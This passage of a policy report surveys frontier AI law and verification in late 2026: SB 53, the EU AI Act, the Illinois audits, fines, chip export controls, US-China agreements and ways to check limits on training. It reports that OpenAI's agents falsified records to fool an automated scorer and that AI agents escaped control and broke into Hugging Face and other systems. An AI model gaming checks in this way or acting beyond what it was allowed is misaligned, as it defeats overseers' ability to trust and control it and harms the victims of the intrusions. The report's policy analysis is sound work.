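Anthropic published a separate document to comply with SB 53, and the attorney general can most easily enforce that one, so a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy is probably not binding. California could argue otherwise, because the law defines a framework broadly enough to describe both documents. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Anthropic can therefore rewrite its voluntary policy, but falsely claiming to follow it would be a legal risk.

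### What Europe adds

The EU AI Act depends less on a developer's own promises. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, whatever its framework contains. The European Commission could therefore find that a company had followed its framework and still broken the law.

Most leading developers rely on a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter write a safety framework, give the Commission a report on each new model, and agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

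Signatories still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can challenge those criteria. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. No state in the table has comparable powers.

The Act mainly covers models that a provider places on the European market, and it exempts much of the research done before then. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage in July, and the Commission would have a hard time applying the Act to a model like that.

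### Independent audits in Illinois

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that those processes work.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* fills several gaps in the White House accord. An auditor must be technically competent and see unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so Illinois may have to decide whether Anthropic's joint investment with Accenture would disqualify Accenture as its auditor.

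The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including the duty to follow its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but can redact trade secrets and security details. Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted copy, so even they may not see the most important evidence.

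### Whether a developer would have to report another July

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Before passing the law, legislators narrowed that term by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Three of the four categories in the final law require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

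The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did little economic damage, so it could qualify only under the fourth category. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records, but OpenAI could argue that they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and a court might agree.

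The deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. If the alert of 27 June had counted as discovery, California's 15 days would have run out on 12 July, during the attack. New York's 72 hours would have run out on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. But the staff who saw that alert didn't think it was serious, and New York's 72 hours start only when a developer has reason to believe that a critical incident has occurred.

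An early report might not have helped Hugging Face either. All three states keep these reports out of public records and publish only anonymised summaries. Officials can pass a report to other agencies, but the laws don't require anyone to warn a likely victim.

### What a fine would cost

A developer with revenue running at $65 billion a year takes in about $124,000 a minute. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about 24 minutes. An EU fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.95 billion, or 11 days of revenue. Illinois also charges $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, which equals about half a second of revenue.

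The developer earns about $178 million a day. If it released a model one day before finishing the safety work its framework requires, and this raised that day's revenue by 1%, the gain would exceed California's maximum fine for a single violation.

The comparison somewhat overstates the EU's maximum fine, which depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If the developer had taken in $10 billion that year, the maximum would be $300 million. The state fines could also add up, since a company may commit several violations at once, but California would have to prove 1,950 violations to reach $1.95 billion.

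A lawsuit would harm a developer more than the fine, because it could expose internal documents and worry customers. The state laws therefore probably have some force against companies that care about their reputation. But a $1 million fine would do little to deter a company that expects a decisive lead from breaking its framework.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The federal government has no general power to approve frontier models. President Biden had required developers to share safety test results with it, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Trump's own order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a voluntary alternative.

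The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release.

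An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump cancelled the signing of a similar order on 21 May because he feared it would hinder America's lead. The final order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Mandatory approval would probably need an act of Congress, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

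Craig McDonogh, who runs the consultancy Ethicore Advisors, objects in a PPC Land article (2026) that careful developers will take part and careless ones won't, and that those who decline face no consequences. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expects leading American developers to cooperate anyway, if only to head off stricter rules. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let the government assess models before release.

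Refusing may also be harder than it looks, since a developer with federal customers could reasonably worry about the consequences. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, worries that the NSA's wide discretion could be used against companies in dispute with the government. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and a judge blocked the designation in March on the grounds that it was retaliation for protected speech.

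The tests cover hacking but not biological weapons or most of what people mean by loss of control. The government can raise concerns about a model, but the order gives it no power to delay one.

### Bills in Congress and the fight over state law

In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require outside audits, transparency reports and incident reports, and would protect whistleblowers. For three years it would also override state laws on the development of AI models, most obviously the three in the table, though states could still regulate how people use AI.

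In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Developers that didn't would be fined at least $1 million a day, which is still under 1% of revenue for the developer in the earlier example. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, both proposals will have to be reintroduced in January.

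Opponents of state AI laws say developers can't work under 50 sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. Trump signed an order that December directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to National Law Review. The president can't cancel a state law by himself, so a lasting override would have to come from Congress or the courts.

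The complaint about conflicting rules is weak for these three laws, though it is reasonable for AI laws in general. Their definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk are almost identical, and a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day one. All three laws also let a developer satisfy incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule.

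Amodei wants a federal law that mostly sets a minimum, and Mowshowitz would let Congress override state rules only on the specific matters the federal law covers. Their position is stronger than the House draft's because the states have moved faster than Congress. If Congress replaced the Illinois audits with weaker ones, developers would face less scrutiny than they do under current law.

### The trade commission and the courts

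The FTC, which might treat a broken safety promise as deception, has opened an inquiry into leading developers. Under its general powers, it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It more often obtains an order forbidding the company to repeat the deception, and a court can impose large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it. An AI developer's voluntary promise could become binding in the same way, though Facebook's case took seven years.

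People harmed by AI can also sue under ordinary law, and may be able to use a developer's failure to follow its own framework as evidence of carelessness. However, New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits over violations of their frontier laws, and California leaves penalties to its attorney general, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. That should help the people suing OpenAI over Hugging Face, but they still have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused them a loss the law recognises.

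Courts have dealt more with chatbots than with AI agents that have escaped human control. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against Character.AI to proceed, brought by a mother whose son had died by suicide. The parties later agreed to settle. A settlement sets no precedent, so it remains unclear how far a developer must go to prevent a rare catastrophe.

Some legislators have proposed giving developers more protection. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would be a bad deal for the public, because a careless developer could avoid liability by publishing the right documents.

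California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered a more demanding bargain. Private bodies approved by the state would certify developers that met their standards, and certified developers would get some protection in injury lawsuits. Certification would be optional, so the bill isn't in the table of binding duties. The certifiers would compete for developers' business, and the state would have to stop them from being lenient to win it.

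From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a directive that treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective products without proving that the maker was careless. It covers only new products and doesn't let companies such as Hugging Face claim for their own losses.

### Enforcement so far

No frontier developer appears to have paid a fine under any of the four laws. New York and Illinois can't impose one before January. California has had the power to do so for 11 months, but its attorney general has not announced any penalty under SB 53, including over the Midas Project's complaint.

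The European Commission has had its full powers over these models only since August. It has started by requesting information and appears to have made no public decision to fine a developer or restrict a model. Formal requests have some force, because a company can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. But the Commission can take years to get from a request to a penalty, and developers release new models every few months.

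The Commission's attempt to examine Mythos shows another difficulty. It reached an agreement with Anthropic on access by 1 June, before it could compel anything. Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to CNBC's sources, cited by PPC Land.

California's emergency office is due to begin publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents in January 2027. If the first summary lists none, after a year in which agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems, California should widen its definition of a critical safety incident.

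## Whether limits can reach developers in other countries

A tougher reporting law in California would have little effect on a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou. A government can restrain foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in its market, withholding something they need, or reaching an agreement with their own government. The United States is withholding chips from China while negotiating with it about AI, and each effort hinders the other.

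### Selling into Europe

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, therefore has the same safety duties as Mistral, in Paris, if both offer models above the Act's threshold. A provider from outside the Union usually has to appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documents and deals with the authorities. Many companies would also rather follow one set of rules worldwide than a separate set for Europe, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect".

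The law has little power over a company that can do without European customers. In September 2024, Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to people and companies based in the EU, but continued to offer them elsewhere. Withholding a model from the EU might satisfy a regulator worried about privacy, but it wouldn't protect European computers from an AI agent that can break into them from anywhere.

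Restricting a foreign developer also doesn't stop people from using model weights it has already published. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. An Italian company could still download the model and run it on its own servers.

The EU AI Act may not cover a model that a foreign developer uses only inside the company. One of its recitals, the introductory passages that guide how courts read a law, excludes models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only to build the next one. A regulator could reply that this work is essential to the eventual product, and no court has settled the point. If the developer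 wins that argument, the Act won't apply to recursive self-improvement until a later model goes on sale.

### Withholding chips

Export controls can hurt a developer that sells nothing abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is possible because very few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so a Malaysian company may need a US government licence to resell a server assembled in Taiwan.

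Companies soon found ways around the controls. Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H800, that stayed within the 2022 limits because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023. Smugglers also supplied better chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024.

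Chinese companies could also legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A new rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

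Under the interim final rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is American. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips installed years ago if the data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company.

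*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak in the number format developers commonly use for training, 750 of them would need about 13 months for a training run of 10^25 operations, the size at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin. A run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the treaty drafted by MIRI's researchers, would take only 39 days. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips, but leaves room to train a useful one. A developer could also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each, although training one model across them would be slow.

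The rule also requires a data centre to know who really owns its customers, which a shell company can hide. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run, though the same chips could train a language model. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear legal authority, because BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently thinking it needed one.

Even perfectly enforced export controls wouldn't stop China from making its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, but that they had ordered few while they built up their own industry. He thinks that industry is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026)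 expect more restrictions to push their companies towards self-sufficiency. Both views could be right if the controls keep China behind for some years but lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry later.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

The controls have clearly hindered Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. In a 2025 study, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere found that about 75% of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China.

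The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk more recently estimated a gap of six or seven months. Chinese developers can be only months behind in models despite being years behind in chips because they have stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips, trained efficiently, and learned from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models.

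These estimates compare publicly available models. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about four months, so the American lead at that time was probably larger than a comparison of public models would indicate. A chip shortage may also matter more in future, because a developer that wants AI to do its research needs enough computing power to run thousands of agents as well as train a model.

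In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The center has an interest in making American models look good, and the test is over a year old, but the difference in safeguards is too large to dismiss.

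Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall a model after that. If they keep doing so and stay seven months behind American developers, then in about seven months anyone will be able to download a model with the dangerous capabilities of today's American models, but without their developers' filters. A restriction that OpenAI places on Astra therefore gives defenders some valuable months to repair their software, but that time will run out even if OpenAI keeps its promise.

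The Chinese government encourages open release. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged other countries in July to take advantage of open-source AI, and later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Publishing weights also wins Chinese companies users they might otherwise struggle to reach. Companies can still choose not to publish, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed.

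### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as "setting up the table", with no major agreement. They didn't hold another for more than two years, which Xiao finds remarkable given how fast AI was developing (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), and officials discussed AI during trade negotiations that September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

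At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) include both agreements. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

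China and the United States also disagree about who should govern AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that two days after the Chinese announcement, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

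The next meeting produced less on frontier models than Bessent had suggested it would. On 10 November he said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect, Bessent instead announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military decision. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. According to Xinhua's account, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain "under human control". Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump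 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

So far, nothing the two countries have announced limits what a developer may train, use or release. The incident channel is the most practical result, but Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own developers report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, usually within four hours. The United States has state laws, but they might not have covered the July attack.

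The channel's usefulness will depend on how serious an incident must be to trigger a notice. Triolo suggests a notice whenever an autonomous agent enters computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that higher threshold, even though a warning would be most useful at that stage, before agents had done much damage.

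Nuclear power offers a precedent. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires a country to warn its neighbours of an accident whose radiation may reach them. They agreed quickly because a warning reveals little of military value. But an AI developer that reports an escape may also reveal what its newest model can do, so Triolo is right to expect the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

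### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese developers already face stricter rules on release than American ones. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Baidu announced its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after regulators approved it. Under a national standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions it ought not to answer.

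Many of these tests concern political content and provide little evidence of whether a model would escape its developer's control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they don't cover internal use, and the European law may not either. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which officials revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it.

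Chinese developers have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments to test their models and set up safety teams, but they did not agree on a level of danger at which they would stop. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had promised in Seoul to stop in the extreme case, but by late 2025 they had still not produced the frameworks they promised. The best Chinese framework came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, which in July 2025 proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross.

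China therefore has officials who can block a model's release, unlike the American federal government. If Beijing decided to limit dangerous models, it would have to write new tests and extend its rules to internal use, but it wouldn't have to create the power to block releases.

### How anyone could check a limit on training

A treaty that limited training would need some way to catch a country or company that trained in secret. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's researchers describe two main approaches: make sure nobody has the necessary chips, or make sure nobody uses them for forbidden training. Their draft agreement would let chips keep running existing services, with inspectors checking what the chips are used for.

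| Method | What it detects | What can evade it | Whether it exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips missing from a register | Smuggling, old stock and undeclared factories | Makers and customs offices keep records, but no international register exists |
| Satellite pictures and power use | Large data centres | Small sites, or sites inside other industrial plants | Researchers and intelligence agencies use both |
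| Inspections and cameras | Chips that someone has added, removed or altered | Sites nobody has declared | Common at nuclear sites, but not under any AI treaty |
| Reports from the chips | Location, and perhaps the type of work | Tampering, or chips without the feature | Nvidia has optional location software; reporting of work is still at the research stage |
| Limits on links between chips | Nothing directly, but they make large training runs harder | Training methods that need little communication | Not under any treaty |
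| Whistleblowers and spies | Secret projects and their purpose | Fear, and keeping each worker's knowledge narrow | Yes, but few people could safely speak out in China |

Power use would reveal only the biggest projects. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At the speed assumed earlier, a developer could perform 10^25 operations in 100 days with about 2,900 chips. They would draw about 4 megawatts, as much as an ordinary factory might use. A run 100 times as large would need around 400 megawatts, as much as 300,000 American homes, and would be very hard to hide. Satellites and electricity meters can therefore help detect training runs at today's frontier, but not runs near the much lower ceilings in the draft treaty and the Sanders-Casar bill. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that sites are difficult to assess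 when they mix old chips with newer, more efficient ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

Counting chips is more promising but would have to be extremely accurate. About 300 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in 100 days. If the world had ten million such chips and a register missed one in 10,000, the 1,000 unregistered chips could do three of these runs at once. Inspectors could safely ignore very small clusters, since 16 chips would need about five years to complete one run. Some governments have begun to collect the information needed for such a count. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

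Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can monitor what enters and leaves those data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that both sides do this jointly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile plants, and rates this as feasible in less than two years. Cameras inside would show whether anyone had moved or modified chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that visiting inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, which would protect trade secrets. If the operator had tampered with 5% of the racks, checking 59 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with.

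The hardest part is telling what a permitted chip is doing. The draft treaty would let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips. In conventional training, many groups of chips work on copies of one model and repeatedly share their corrections. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, every round of corrections is about two terabytes, while a chatbot's answer to a customer is a few kilobytes of text. Slow connections would therefore severely hamper training but barely affect the chatbot.

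Training methods are eroding that distinction. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, which matched ordinary training in their experiments while communicating 500 times less. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks to an inspector much like serving customers. The draft treaty would also let inspectors limit how fast chips run, which helps, but nobody has shown that a government's best engineers could not get around these limits.

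Chipmakers could add a feature that checks a chip's location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal from a trusted server reaches a chip and returns within five milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. This would reveal that someone had shipped a chip from Singapore to Shanghai. But the Chinese government is unlikely to trust an American chip that reports its location to foreigners. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip the company had designed for China, contained a back door. Both sides would have to examine the design, and any Chinese chips would need the same feature.

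Whistleblowers can reveal projects that satellites would not detect. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspections, but secretly built a weapons program called Biopreparat. Western governments learned how large it was after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its laboratories, defected in 1989, about 15 years after the program began. If an AI treaty relied on defectors, governments could easily learn of a forbidden model only after it was finished.

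### Nuclear material and ozone

Nuclear safeguards work because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can measure both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. In a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error could hide the loss of 80 kilograms, so the agency also uses cameras and seals. AI chips are easier to account for because each is a separate object with a serial number. But a stolen or secretly trained model is a file that anyone can copy, so inspectors must catch the training run.

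India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. All four lost most of their access to civilian nuclear trade, though suppliers made an exception for India in 2008. Their governments wanted nuclear weapons enough to accept this severe penalty.

The treaty also let five of the strongest countries, including the United States and China, keep their weapons without inspection. An AI agreement would have to start with the two strongest countries, so Cold War missile treaties are a closer match. Soviet leaders long refused on-site inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. The United States did not station inspectors beside a Soviet missile factory until 1988.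 An AI treaty couldn't wait 15 years for inspectors, because satellites could verify much less.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, went better. Only a few companies made the chemicals, so governments could count what was produced, imported and exported. Substitutes could be developed. Members also agreed to stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries lost another trading partner each time a country joined. Every country in the United Nations has now ratified it.

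China stayed out of the protocol at first and joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to a fund that would help developing countries pay to comply. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Outsiders could detect the breach without China's permission because CFC-11 drifts across borders, but they couldn't detect an AI training run this way.

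An AI agreement could copy the trade rule by letting only members buy advanced chips. That would be a serious threat to most countries but a weaker one to China, whose companies have ordered few H200s, though they might order more if the United States offered better chips. Following the example of the protocol's fund, the agreement could also offer China something it wants, such as shared medical applications or newer chips inside monitored data centres. Amodei would keep export controls in place while negotiating, which would preserve the American lead but rule out newer chips, the most obvious offer.

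### Whether China would stop

People who say that China would agree to limits can cite its actions as well as its speeches. China accepts inspections of its chemical plants under the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention and has hosted hundreds of them. It made its chatbot companies wait for approval while ChatGPT was already on sale abroad. Its leaders also have a selfish reason to fear AI that nobody controls, since the Communist Party has always been wary of rivals for power. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that countries can cooperate in practical ways while they compete.

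But China has not offered to limit its training runs, and its record on arms control is mixed. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, long after it had built nuclear weapons. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan, and it could drop the AI dialogue for a similar reason. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told VOA that September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks a freeze is unattractive to China because it is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

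The opposite claim, that China will never stop, is no better supported, because nobody has offered it a mutual halt. The American government also opposes a mutual halt. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he wouldn't allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology, so any Chinese official who favoured a treaty would have had nobody to negotiate with. A treaty would also require the United States to let Chinese inspectors near the data centres of Google and OpenAI, and it would be hard to win support for that in Washington under any president.

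If China refused, the United States could still slow down for a while. If American developers stopped with a lead of *L* months, and Chinese developers then advanced at a fraction *s* of the earlier American pace, the Chinese developers would catch up after *L*/*s* months. A seven-month lead would last seven months at the full pace and 14 months at half of it. A slower pace is plausible, since Chinese developers would have fewer chips and no new American models to learn from. Fourteen months would cover the shorter end of the extra year or two of alignment research that Amodei wants, but a pause that long would use up the whole lead.
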